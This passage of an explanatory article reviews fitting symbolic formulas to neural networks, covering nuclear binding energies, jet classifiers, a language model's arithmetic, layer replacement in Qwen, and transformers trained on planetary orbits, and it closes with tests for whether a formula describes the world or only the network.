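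*Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in nuclear binding energy prediction* (2024) also extracted a formula from a network, and it performs about as well as that of Kitouni and colleagues. The network's connections are adjustable functions of one variable, which are well suited to symbolic regression. The formula had an error of 4.2 MeV on nuclei with even numbers of both protons and neutrons, so it did not have to account for the differences between even and odd numbers of either particle. The review *Advancing Nuclear Physics with Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that such work can uncover terms like those of the standard formula, but cautions that a readable representation "is not by itself autonomous law discovery".

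Kitouni and colleagues call their own formula less interpretable than the standard one and acknowledge that their symbolic regression produced no fully interpretable improvement on what physicists already had. They also note that nobody has a good numerical measure of interpretability, which makes progress hard to track. Translating between a network's parts and a field's concepts, they add, requires working closely with experts.

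### Known terms instead of a free search

Two members of the group, Trifinopoulos and Williams, returned to the problem with Richardson in 2025. They fitted the components of the penultimate layer with terms that physicists already used, instead of letting a program search for formulas.

The sum of the first two components closely followed the standard formula, apart from shell effects. The third needed an extra term proportional to |Z − N|/A, which some earlier mass formulas also contain. No sine was necessary. This shows that features of this kind can have a more physical description than the one a free search returned. It doesn't prove that the earlier sine was avoidable, because the network was not the one from 2024.

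The remaining components had a simple structure of their own. Each was roughly a number that depended only on Z plus a number that depended only on N:

correction ≈ F_Z(Z) + F_N(N)

For example, the correction for a nucleus with 50 protons and 70 neutrons is one number for "50 protons" plus another for "70 neutrons". Robert Jaffe and collaborators described this pattern in 1969, and Richardson and colleagues believe physicists had since forgotten it.

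They combined the smooth terms with one constant for each value of Z and one for each value of N, 249 in all, and added special terms near four nuclei in which both numbers are magic. When each nucleus was predicted by a fit that excluded it, the error was 0.37 MeV, about a twelfth of the 2024 formula's error. But 249 constants for 2,325 nuclei amount to a lookup table attached to a formula, and the table has no value for a proton number for which no nucleus has been measured.

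Richardson and colleagues also tested the pattern without the network, which makes it more than a description of the network. They took WS4, a leading physics model with an error of 0.28 MeV, and corrected each of its predictions using its errors on neighbouring nuclei. If the pattern is real, the useful neighbours should be those with the same Z or the same N.

| Neighbours used for the correction | Error of WS4 after correction |
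|---|---|
| None | 0.279 MeV |
| Nearest, with the same Z or N | 0.175 MeV |
| Nearest, with both Z and N different | 0.277 MeV |

Both corrections used up to four neighbours, but only the first helped. A refined version reduced the error to 0.115 MeV. Studying the network's features led to a simple statement about nuclei that anyone can check against measurements.

In the group's newest paper, *Learning Nuclear Structure with AI*, Giacalone, Trifinopoulos and Williams (2026) extended the network to predict the sizes of nuclei and how far their shapes depart from a sphere. Training on several quantities together reduced the error in the charge radius from 0.076 to 0.0147 femtometres. They give no formulas for these predictions and say they have not yet worked out how the predictions arise inside the network.

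### How accurate mass models are now

Both the 2024 formula and the standard one are far less accurate than current mass models. According to *Bridging Theory and Data* (2026), models that combine a smooth formula with shell corrections have errors of about 0.3 MeV, and models based on nuclear density functional theory, a more fundamental quantum calculation, have errors of about 0.5 MeV. Astrophysicists need an accuracy of about 0.1 MeV to simulate the rapid capture of neutrons that creates many heavy elements.

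Some machine-learning models already have errors below that. *Conflation of Ensemble-Learned Nuclear Mass Models for Enhanced Precision* (2025) reports an error of 0.065 MeV after correcting six physics models and averaging them. However, that figure covers all known masses, and Richardson and colleagues warn that errors can look much too small when they include nuclei from the training data. Their own network had an error below 0.01 MeV on the nuclei it was trained on.

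New measurements provide a cleaner test. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Further exploration of the machine-learning-based nuclear mass table*, compared several models on 23 nuclei whose masses had been measured since 2022:

| Model | Error on the 23 new nuclei |
|---|---|
| Physics models refined by machine learning | 0.51–0.58 MeV |
| Finite-range droplet model | 0.752 MeV |
| Duflo–Zuker model | 0.785 MeV |
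| WS4 | 1.058 MeV |
| Standard liquid-drop formula | 3.275 MeV |

The refined models did best, but their errors were still about five times what astrophysicists need. WS4's error was almost four times its usual 0.28 MeV. The standard formula had by far the largest error, 3.3 MeV, but it was about as accurate on the new nuclei as on the old ones.

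## Fitting formulas to classifiers and language models

A network that predicts binding energies outputs a physical quantity, so a formula can predict the same quantity. A classifier outputs a probability and a language model outputs text, so it is less obvious what a formula should match.

### Scores and probabilities

A classifier with two classes first computes a score s, which can be any number, and then passes it through a squashing function to get a probability. The usual function is the sigmoid:

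p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Scores of 5 and 10 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995. A formula fitted to the score has to reproduce the difference between 5 and 10, although it hardly affects the classification. A formula fitted to the probability can ignore that difference, but it has to include the squashing function, which uses up nodes. (Wetzel's gradient method avoids the problem by discarding the outer function.)

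The most common measure of a classifier's performance doesn't show whether a formula has the right squashing function. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class gets a higher output than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the outputs matters. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, give a clear example. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of particle jet using only n, the number of particles in the jet, and PySR returned these formulas among others:

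| Nodes | Formula | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.7/n | 0.839 | 11.34 |
| 5 | tanh(850.9/n²) | 0.839 | 3.43 |
| 9 | 0.94 tanh(21,036(0.005 + 1/n)³) | 0.839 | 1.08 |

The calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies. For a jet of ten particles, the first formula gives 1.77, which is too large to be a probability. But all three formulas fall steadily as n rises, so they put the jets in the same order and have the same AUC. Anyone who wants to use the outputs as probabilities has to check the calibration as well.

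### Neural collapse

A classifier's penultimate layer can also be a poor place to look for formulas. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reported that, late in training, the last-layer features of training examples from the same class converge towards their average. The class averages also approach an arrangement in which they are all equally far from one another, which for three classes is an equilateral triangle.

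Suppose a network that separates cats from dogs has collapsed completely, and one of its features is 3 for every cat and −1 for every dog. Searching for a formula that fits this feature means solving the original classification problem, because the feature contains no intermediate quantity that would make the search easier. In a completely collapsed network with ten classes, at most nine principal components would have any variance, however wide the layer was, and they would encode only the class.

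The features of real networks usually don't collapse completely. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) notes that collapse is provably optimal for standard training objectives, but *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) reports that in practice the deepest features vary less within each class than those of earlier layers but don't collapse exactly. According to *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026), collapse typically emerges once the training error is close to zero. The danger is therefore greatest when a network can separate its training classes perfectly and training continues long afterwards. Stopping training earlier or fitting an earlier layer should leave more variation, although the output is not a simple weighted sum of an earlier layer's features.

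### Quark and gluon jets

Collapse should be weak in the jet classifier, because its two classes overlap too much for the training error to approach zero. A jet is a narrow spray of particles that a quark or a gluon produces in a collider. Gluons radiate more, so their jets tend to contain more particles, but many jets could have come from either a quark or a gluon.

Vent and colleagues trained ParticleNet-Lite, a small graph network, on 400,000 jets simulated with the program Pythia. The network computes features for each particle and averages them over the jet, which gives 64 numbers. Further layers turn these into the probability that the jet came from a quark. The network's AUC was 0.902.

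They then computed the principal components of the 64 numbers and trained new classifiers on them. The first component alone gave an AUC of 0.879, the first three gave 0.891, and five recovered nearly all the performance. To interpret the components, they looked for known jet quantities that correlated with them. The correlations below follow from the mutual-information values in the paper.

| Component | Best-matching quantity | Correlation |
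|---|---|---|
| 1 | number of particles, plus a term for the variety of particle types | 0.96 |
| 2 | width of the jet, with the effect of particle number removed | 0.84 |
| 3 | a composite measure of how the particles share the momentum | 0.68 |

The first match is convincing, since the number of particles alone has a correlation of 0.95. The third is weaker because the researchers built the composite measure after trying various combinations. They found no single quantity that matched the fourth component, and the fifth was related to the share of energy in charged particles.

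The formulas, however, did not come from these components. Vent and colleagues chose seven known quantities, trained a separate small network on them, and ran PySR on that network's output. The formula they selected has 26 nodes:

0.89 tanh³(0.008C²/(p²(C − 0.29)²) − 0.008Sr + 0.56/n) + 0.061

Here n is the number of particles in hundreds, S is the variety of particle types, and r describes how the energy spreads out from the jet's axis. The quantity p is high when a few particles carry most of the momentum, and C combines the momenta and separations of pairs of particles. The table compares the AUCs on jets from Pythia and from Herwig, a simulation program that models particle formation differently. None of the models was trained on Herwig jets.

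| Model | Pythia | Herwig |
|---|---|---|
| ParticleNet-Lite | 0.902 | 0.804 |
| Small network with seven quantities | 0.874 | 0.796 |
| Formula | 0.874 | 0.801 |

The formula matched the small network, so the gap of 0.028 to ParticleNet-Lite came from replacing the individual particles with seven summary quantities. The small network was fairly easy to match, though. The researchers trained it for this comparison on the unscaled inputs that the search used, and it did worse than another network in the study, which reached 0.884 with the same seven quantities.

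The gap is also wider when the sample of quark jets must be very pure. With the threshold set to accept 30% of the quark jets, the formula let through one gluon jet in 68, while a classifier using the five principal components let through one in 93. On Herwig jets, all three models did much worse and the differences between them nearly vanished.

The researchers repeated the search five times and got five different formulas, each with an AUC of 0.874. All five contain the same five quantities, so the choice of quantities seems fairly reliable, but the algebra does not. In the formula above, for example, the first term becomes infinite at C = 0.29, so a jet with that value gets the maximum score of 0.951 regardless of how many particles it has. The other four formulas do nothing special at 0.29. A physicist can reasonably conclude that these five quantities together carry most of the useful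 information, but has little reason to look for a physical explanation of the squared C − 0.29 in the denominator.

### A language model's arithmetic

Tan and colleagues treated a whole language model as a function of numbers. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, questions such as "What is 193 + 374?", extracted a number from each reply, and ran PySR on the results. The four tasks were addition, multiplication, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and counting the ones in a string of binary digits.

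They report that the correct formula was on the front for every task except counting, but that PySR's selection rule never chose it. They take this as a sign that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes some systematic errors. The complete fronts are in a notebook, SymTorch's *LLM Learned Operations*, which used 50 pairs of numbers, 50 temperatures and 25 strings of four digits. (The paper's own table appears to misprint three of the four chosen formulas, so the ones here come from the notebook.)

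| Task | Simple formula on the front | Its loss | Loss of the chosen formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | x₀ + x₁ | 8,858 | 1,009 |
| Multiplication | x₀x₁ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁶ |
| Temperature | 2.08x + 19.07 | 35,219 | 1,416 |

The temperature formula has the right form but the wrong constants; the correct formula is 1.8x + 32. For addition, x₀ + x₁ had by far the highest score, 1.42 against 0.11 for the chosen formula, but the rule excluded it because its loss was above the cutoff.

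The chosen formula for temperature shows what the extra nodes were for:

F = x(1.678 + 1/(x − 168.86) + 1/(x − 129.65) + 1/(x − 51.87)) + 32.11

Each fraction becomes very large near one particular temperature. Evaluating the formula at a few whole numbers gives:

| Celsius | Correct Fahrenheit | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 86 | 81 |
| 52 | 126 | 510 |
| 130 | 266 | 624 |
| 169 | 336 | 1,544 |

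The formula probably has spikes near 52, 130 and 169 degrees because a few of the 50 recorded answers were badly wrong, and the search reduced its loss by placing a spike next to each of them. The model is unlikely to follow a rule that goes wrong at those particular angles.

The losses for addition support this explanation. One answer wrong by 600 adds 600²/50 = 7,200 to the mean squared error. In one of the notebook's runs, adding one spike near x₀ = 69 to the formula x₀ + x₁ cut the loss from 8,858 to 1,657, a fall of 7,201. For multiplication, one answer wrong by about 915,000 would account for almost all of the loss for the formula x₀x₁.

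Such formulas are useless for predicting other answers. The chosen addition formula has a spike near x₀ = 70.16, so it gives about −2,460 for 70 + 500. Both it and the multiplication formula also contain the sine of a whole number. The sines of successive whole numbers vary irregularly, so a search can easily use them to single out one number without affecting its neighbours.

Some of the errors may come from the notebook's code instead of the model. The notebook prints a reply to the question about 30 degrees, which works through the calculation and correctly ends with 86, but doesn't give the answer in the requested format. In that case the code takes the first number directly after an equals sign, which here is the 54 in "F = 54 + 32", so it would record a right answer as wrong. If this happened during the experiment, part of the formula describes how the code read the replies.

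The counting task had the worst results. The average recorded answer was 2.92, although a random string of four binary digits contains two ones on average. The chosen formula has 29 nodes and seven constants for only 16 possible strings, so it is close to a lookup table. Tan and colleagues suggest the errors may be linked to theoretical results that transformers cannot in general count exactly in inputs of arbitrary length, but those results can't explain mistakes on strings of four digits.

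With so few questions, a list of the wrong answers would be more informative than any of these formulas. A larger sample and a loss that gives less weight to outliers would make a fairer test of whether the model's errors follow a pattern.

### Replacing layers of a language model

In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues looked inside a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It has 28 blocks, and each contains a small feed-forward network that takes 1,536 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), expands them to 8,960 and reduces them to 1,536 again. Fitting formulas with 1,536 input variables would be hopeless, so the researchers compressed the problem first:

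1. Convert the layer's inputs to principal components and keep the first 32.
2. Do the same with its outputs and keep the first eight.
3. Run PySR on 6,000 samples to find a formula for each of the eight outputs in terms of the 32 inputs.
4. Replace the layer with the formulas, and convert their eight outputs back into 1,536 numbers.

They measured the damage in perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The original model's perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text was 10.62. Changing layers 7, 14 and 21 raised it by these amounts:

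| Change to the three layers | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Compress inputs and outputs, keep the original layers | 3.11 |
| Compress, and replace the layers with formulas | 3.14 |
| Pass the inputs straight through | 6.97 |

Compression therefore caused 99% of the loss, and the formulas added almost nothing. The modified model processed 8.3% more tokens per second, about the same gain as skipping the layers altogether.

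Tan and colleagues later tested each layer separately and replaced the least sensitive ones first, all of which were in the middle of the model. The next table shows the increase in perplexity for each method and the gain in speed with formulas.

| Layers changed | Compression only | Formulas | Layers skipped | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% |
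| 5 | 4.27 | 3.42 | 4.56 | 12.6% |
| 10 | 58.73 | 19.72 | 40.82 | 28.8% |

With ten layers changed, the formulas did far less damage than the original layers with compressed inputs and outputs, so compression does not set a fixed limit on how well formulas can do. In layer 1, however, compression raised the perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982, so a good result in the middle layers does not guarantee one in the others.

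Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not yet very competitive as a way to speed up a model, but they say that no similar model beats the modified one on both speed and perplexity. This holds for up to four replaced layers. With five, its perplexity is 14.21, the same as that of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is 14% faster. Perplexities are only roughly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. The test text came from the same collection as the text used to fit the formulas, so the loss could be larger on other kinds of writing.

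The experiment is mainly about efficiency, because the formulas do little to explain the model. Their variables are principal components of a layer's activations, and nobody has worked out what these represent. A reader who knew that output component 3 depends on the product of input components 5 and 9 would learn nothing about language from it. Three layers also need 24 such formulas. The formulas capture only a small part of what the layers contribute. Skipping the least sensitive layer raises perplexity by 0.57 and replacing it with formulas raises it by 0.44, so the formulas recover about a fifth of that layer's benefit.

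### Local formulas

When no short formula fits a network everywhere, one can fit a formula to its behaviour around a single input. LIME, a widely used method, does this with a linear formula. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, uses symbolic regression instead, and SymTorch includes a version of it. The program takes the real data points nearest to the chosen input and adds random points around it. It then searches for the formula s that minimises

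Σ w(z)(f(z) − s(z))² + M Σ (f(z) − s(z))²

where f is the network. The first sum covers the random points, and the weight w(z) shrinks with distance from the chosen input. The second covers the real neighbours, and M sets how much they count.

Tan and colleagues compared LIME and SLIME on eight everyday datasets, with five random inputs from each. On the six classification datasets, LIME's formula gave a different class from the network's for most nearby points in 11 of 30 cases, and SLIME's did so in two. On the two regression datasets, SLIME had the higher R² in all ten cases. The comparison probably favours SLIME, because its formulas were tested on the kind of neighbourhood they were fitted to, while LIME ran with its default settings.

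Even so, SLIME's R² was negative in four of the ten regression cases. One of the four was the most readable formula for Californian house prices:

price ≈ 1.43x₀/x₅ − 0.36x₂

In this dataset, x₀ is the median income of a district, x₅ is the average household size and x₂ is the average number of rooms. The formula's R² was −0.17, even though it seems sensible that prices rise with income per person. Even a good local formula applies only near its own input. Formulas from different inputs can have different variables and shapes, so they usually can't be combined into one equation.

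### Programs from small recurrent networks

Symbolic regression has worked better on networks whose internal states are really whole numbers or bits. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used it to turn recurrent networks into short Python programs. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and updates a set of features, its hidden state, at each step:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

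yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Their system, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. The hidden state can still be an arbitrary mixture of the quantities that matter, so MIPS transforms the weights to undo some of the mixing. It then checks whether the hidden states fall into tight clusters or onto a regular grid. In one dimension, for example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can replace them with the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

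In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which here were the current digit of the answer and the carry. The functions f and g then become small tables of bits, and the search must find a formula that reproduces them exactly. The digit is 1 if an odd number of the three incoming bits (one from each number and the old carry) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are.

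Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of bits or integers, excluding any that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Current language models are far better at programming, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

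Rounding makes this approach effective because it removes small errors, such as when a hidden state of 2.98 becomes exactly 3. With continuous features, these errors would grow over later steps. *Weights to Code* (2026) applies the same idea to transformers. Its Discrete Transformer has discrete internal steps by design, so symbolic regression can extract a program without a separate rounding stage. But the method requires training a special network from the start, and it does not provide a way to extract programs from ordinary language models such as Llama or Qwen.

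## Testing whether the formula describes the world or only the network

Because we know how to add, we can tell that strange spikes in a formula for a language model's arithmetic don't belong there. We can't check a new scientific formula this way, because nobody knows the right answer. Planetary orbits make a good test case because the true law is known. Several groups have trained networks on orbits and looked for that law inside them, with conflicting results.

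### Three errors

At each input, let t be the true value, n the network's value and f the formula's value. Write d(a, b) for the root-mean-square difference between two of these over a set of inputs. There are then three errors:

- d(f, n), the formula against the network
- d(n, t), the network against the world
- d(f, t), the formula against the world

The first two limit the third:

|d(n, t) − d(f, n)| ≤ d(f, t) ≤ d(n, t) + d(f, n)

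This is the triangle inequality, which also says that one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together. When the first two errors are about equal, it allows almost anything. If both are 0.2, the formula's error against the world can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. The exact value depends on how the two differences are related:

d(f, t)² = d(f, n)² + d(n, t)² + 2 × average of (f − n)(n − t)

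If the formula's differences from the network are uncorrelated with the network's errors, the last term is zero and the formula is less accurate than the network. The formula can be more accurate if it tends to fall below the network's output where that output is too high and above it where it is too low, because the last term is then negative.

Here is an invented example with two networks that have learned an inverse-square force imperfectly:

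| Distance | True force | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 110 |
| 2 | 25 | 29 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 |

Suppose the search returns the form c/r² for both networks. Least squares gives c = 100 for network A and c = 110 for network B. The formula for A differs from the network by 2.4 but gives the true force exactly, so it has filtered out the network's errors. The formula for B matches the network exactly, so it has the same error, a force that is 10% too strong at every distance.

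A short formula leaves out irregular mistakes like those of network A but can reproduce a simple, regular mistake without any extra nodes. Fidelity does not reveal such a mistake, and the formula for network B has the higher fidelity.

### Gravitation from the solar system

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) trained a graph network on the motion of 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. It used positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals from 1980 to 2013, with the first 30 years for training and the last three for validation.

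For each pair of bodies, the network computes one vector from their displacement and their masses. It adds this vector to the total for one body and subtracts it from the total for the other, following Newton's third law. It then divides each body's total by the body's mass to get the acceleration, following Newton's second law. Training fitted the masses along with the network's other parameters, except for the Sun's mass, which was fixed at 1.

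This design also settles whether the messages are forces or accelerations, which was unclear in the earlier particle experiments. If two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces, and the first accelerates three times as much as the second, then the first must have a third of the second's mass.

PySR then searched for a formula for the pair vector, using 500 examples and testing more than 100 million formulas. The one with the highest score was

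Fₓ = −Gm₁m₂Δx/r³

which is the x-component of Newton's law of gravitation. The other two components gave similar results.

Orbits calculated with the network drifted away from the true ones after several months. The formula's orbits stayed closer, even though the search had used only the network's forces to find it. But the formula relied on the masses that the network had learned, which were wrong by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and trained the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%, and the orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

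The data can't determine every mass well. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so the only evidence for it is its pull on other bodies. Venus has no moon, and Saturn's small moon Phoebe barely affects anything nearby. Errors were largest for bodies like these, and refitting strengthened this pattern.

There are two reasons to be cautious about calling this a discovery from observations. First, the positions came from an ephemeris, a table that NASA calculates by fitting a model of gravity to observations. The data are therefore much smoother than telescope measurements and already obey Newton's law of gravity, apart from small corrections. Second, much of the answer was built in. The network already included Newton's second and third laws of motion, and random rotations during training trained it to treat all directions in space alike. The method still had to find how the force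 depends on distance and on the two masses. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result was possible only because of these assumptions.

### Five laws from one transformer

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters and no built-in physics on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer received the positions of the planets and their star as tokens, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and had to predict the next positions. At 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

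They then asked whether the transformer could easily learn about forces, as one might expect if it had been using Newton's laws all along. They fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on a new task:

1. They gave it the true strength of the force in about 9,000 systems with one planet and one star, plus two moments from each of 1,000 test systems.
2. They recorded its predictions for other moments in the test systems, choosing moments that closely resembled the training examples.
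3. They drew 1,000 of these predictions at random and ran PySR on them, with the two masses and the distance as inputs.
4. They repeated the third step until they had five samples, which they call galaxies.

The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's. The table shows what the search returned. The last column is an independent calculation from the range of masses in the simulations, assuming the formulas use solar masses.

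| Sample | Formula for the force | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) | oscillates, but tends to grow with distance and shrink for heavier stars |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | 0.5403 for every planet |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | jumps between 0.54 and 1 |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | jumps between −1 and 1 |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | swings between 0.54 and 1 about 47 times |

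As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple model that was given the true positions, velocities and masses. It predicted each force from the two most similar training examples. The same search, run on this model's predictions, returned Newton's law for all five samples. Newton's law needs about ten nodes, and the limit was 20, so the search was able to find it.

The test somewhat favors the control, because the test moments were chosen for their similarity to training examples, and a model that copies from similar examples benefits most from this choice. The control still rules out the search settings as the only cause of the failure. The transformer's predictions must have been much further from Newton's law than the control's.

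A second transformer, trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better. The search returned m₁/e^r, which at least grows with one of the masses and falls with distance. But between distances of 10 and 11, it falls by 63%, while the true force falls by 17%.

### Five laws or five failed fits

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Judging by the formulas, a simpler explanation is that no short formula fitted the predictions and the search returned whatever scored best.

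The second formula is practically a constant. Planets in the simulations have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so 2.19m₁ is always close to zero, its cosine is close to 1, and the cosine of 1 is 0.5403. The true force, however, varies by a factor of 10,000 with the planet's mass alone.

The third and fourth formulas have the opposite problem. For a typical planet, changing the mass by 0.01% can take either of them through a full cycle, so their values look almost random. The constant 8569.2 in the fourth also has no special meaning, since a sine repeats every 2π and 5.2 would have nearly the same effect. That formula is negative about half the time, although the strength of a force can't be negative.

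The obvious check is to compare each formula's loss with the loss of the best constant, as in the Pareto front for the particle messages. Vafa and colleagues report no losses for the five formulas, so we can't tell whether any of the formulas describes the transformer's predictions better than a constant would.

The paper describes the galaxies as different sets of solar systems, but according to its appendix, each one is a random draw from the same test set. All five samples also used the same fine-tuned transformer, which is one fixed function. If a short formula described that function well, it should fit all five samples about equally well. The five different formulas are therefore a sign of an unstable search rather than of five laws.

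The experiment is still good evidence that the transformer's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but it is weak evidence about what they follow instead. A separate test, which didn't use symbolic regression, supports the same conclusion. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose targets were simple functions of the positions, velocities and masses. It often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in similar states.

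### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

The formulas describe the transformer after fine-tuning, so they may not describe what it had learned from the orbits before. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed useful features. They compared fine-tuning with a linear readout, which leaves the original transformer unchanged and predicts the force as a weighted sum of its features. The table gives the results on 50 test sets from outside the training range.

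| Method | Average percentage error | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw inputs | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear readout of the transformer's features | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The features therefore contained much more information about forces than the fine-tuned predictions suggested. During fine-tuning, units that had tracked a planet's speed and distance came to track them less closely, while units that tracked mass hardly changed. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass as the Sun.

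That explanation fits another of the experiments better than it fits the five laws. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of our solar system, which has only one star. For the five laws, they report using thousands of systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

Nor did the unchanged transformer yield Newton's law. The formula that Internò and colleagues obtained from the linear readout is

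F ≈ P(r, m₂) + 1/r²

where P is a leftover expression that they label as noise. An inverse-square term is a real improvement on nested cosines. But Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses, and here the planet's mass is missing and the star's appears only in the noise.

A linear readout also can't show that the transformer uses forces to predict orbits. The researchers fit the readout's weights to the true forces, so the fit would find any combination of features that correlates with them.

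### Forces or ellipses

A network can predict orbits correctly without using forces. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained why, and continuing an ellipse is a good way to predict where a planet will go. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that one training setting can determine whether a transformer's features resemble Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces.

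The setting is the context length, the number of past positions that the transformer can use. With only two, it can estimate the next position from

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + a(Δt)²

where Δt is the time step and a the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the Sun. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, the time step was 0.2, so for a planet at distance 1 with an acceleration of 1, the bend is 0.04 per step. To get it right, the transformer has to work out the acceleration, and therefore the force.

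With a long context, there is another way. If the Sun is at the origin, every point (x, y) on an elliptical orbit satisfies

r = p − eₓx − e_y y

where r is the distance from the Sun and p, eₓ and e_y are constants for that orbit. Three positions are enough to find the constants, and using 100 positions averages out small errors.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths and used linear readouts to look for features of the force and of the ellipse. The force features were its strength and components, and the ellipse features were the lengths of the two axes and a vector along the longer one.

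| Context length | R² for force features | R² for ellipse features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformers with long contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing ellipses over forces.

The ellipse and the force law both describe these data correctly, because each simulation had one planet and a fixed Sun, and every orbit was an exact ellipse. If a second heavy planet disturbed the first, the orbit would no longer be an ellipse, but the same force law would still hold between each pair of bodies. So a formula that correctly describes the world may still not be the law a physicist is looking for.

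Liu and colleagues did not run symbolic regression. They found forces and ellipses because they knew to look for them, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

They also offer a reason for the earlier transformer's failure. Rounding coordinates into tokens removes the information that neighbouring positions are close together, so the transformer has to learn this from the data. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of position from the token embeddings had an R² of only 0.86. A network can't calculate a planet's distance from the Sun without representing the planet's position. However, this transformer predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers may well represent position better than its embeddings do.

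The orbit studies suggest six tests for a formula when the truth is unknown.

### New seeds and new samples

Training starts from random constants, and a different random seed gives a different network from the same data. One can also keep the network and fit formulas to several samples of its predictions. These two kinds of repetition detect different problems:

| Same formula for different samples from one network? | Same formula for networks with different seeds? | Likely explanation |
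|---|---|---|
| No | No | The search is unreliable, or no short formula fits |
| Yes | No | The formula describes one particular network |
| Yes | Yes | The formula comes from something that all the networks share |

Networks trained from different seeds may agree because they have learned the real law, because their data has the same fault, or because they share a design. Their agreement alone isn't enough to determine which.

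Formulas that look different can give nearly the same values, so it is better to compare their predictions on a common set of inputs. For the five force laws, this would mean testing each formula on the other four samples.

Training the network repeatedly also shows which constants the data determine. Lemos and colleagues trained theirs with ten seeds and used the spread of the learned masses as a rough guide to how uncertain they were. They warn that the spread is not a proper error estimate, because it reflects where training happened to stop.

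### A planted law

One can test whether a method can recover the right kind of law by simulating data from a known law and running the whole procedure on them. Keyon Vafa argues for this in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* because a model's success on problems where we know the truth gives us more reason to trust it on problems where we don't.

The simulated data should have the same size, range and noise as the real data. If the procedure misses the law planted in the simulated data, its failure to find a law in the real data is very weak evidence that none exists. If it recovers the planted law, a failure on the real data is stronger evidence, although the real law may be more complicated than the planted one.

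Tests should use data simulated under more than one law, because a network with a lot of physics built in might return an inverse-square force whatever the data contain. Simulating the solar system with a force proportional to 1/r³ would test whether the design that Lemos and colleagues used has this problem. The particle experiments are somewhat reassuring, since graph networks with less physics built in yielded the right law for several different forces.

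The control in the transformer study showed that the search could find Newton's law in good predictions, but it didn't test whether a transformer trained and fine-tuned in this way could produce such predictions. One could test this by fine-tuning a transformer already known to contain force features, such as one with a context of two.

### Direct symbolic regression

If a search on the original data finds the same formula, the formula isn't an artifact of the network, and the network may have been unnecessary. If the search finds a different formula that is shorter and more accurate on new data, the first formula probably contains some of the network's errors.

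A failed direct search is weak evidence that the formula describes only the network, because the network may have been needed to make the problem small enough to search. Lemos and colleagues used a network for this reason, and expected a direct search to take orders of magnitude longer.

A smaller version of the direct search may still be possible. The Sun causes nearly all of a planet's acceleration, so someone could ignore the other planets and search for a formula that relates each planet's acceleration to its distance from the Sun. This wouldn't show how the force depends on the planet's mass, but it would provide an independent check on the inverse-square law.

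### Data from outside the training range

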